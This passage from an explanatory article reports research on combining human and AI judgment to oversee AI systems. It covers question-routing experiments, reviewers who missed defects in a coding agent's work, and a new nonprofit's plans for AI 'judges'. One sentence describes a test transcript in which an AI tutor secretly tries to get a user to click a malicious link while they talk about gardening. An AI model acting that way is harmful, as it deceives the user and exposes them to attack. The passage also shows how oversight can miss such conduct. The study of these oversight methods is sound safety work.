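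In the other, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed people only those it had low confidence in. This worked for questions that consist of separate lookups. On FACTS Search, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the model alone. On the 17 questions about suspicious assistants, accuracy fell to zero, although the model alone got 14 right. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model split the question into ten tasks about weeds, plants and cats, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

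Help can also leave reviewers overconfident. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of tests for specific faults.

Neither routing experiment used experts, and Xu and colleagues point out that experts could produce quite different results, especially on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. An expert might fix far more than 25% of the errors on such questions. But the model was also small, and a stronger one would leave fewer errors to fix.

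### Plans for further research

A follow-up project in spring 2026 looked for tasks where people could correct more of the AI's errors. According to Manifund's *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, it aimed to collect conversations in which people and AI systems each identify harm with less than 70% accuracy, and to improve the methods for calculating confidence and routing questions. If both were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the model would be wrong and people right on 21% of all questions, compared with 8.9% in the earlier test. Low accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a share this high, because people and the model may fail on the same questions.

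Researchers who ran the fact-checking experiment have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that is hiring in London and has an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. For its first six months, it plans to concentrate on better "judges", which are people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI's behaviour is correct and in line with what people want. It will compare judges on a public leaderboard covering many kinds of task. Later, it hopes to bring the best judges into the training, testing and monitoring of leading models. It also hopes to work on the instructions that judges follow, because even a perfect judge would approve bad behaviour if its instructions were incomplete.

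The founders argue that most research on overseeing AI replaces human judges with language models because the models are cheaper and faster, and so doesn't use people's strengths. They expect people to remain better than AI at some things for many years, but accept that combining the two will become harder as models overtake people on more tasks. Their leaderboard will also need a trustworthy answer key, and reasonable people may disagree about the right answers to questions about values.
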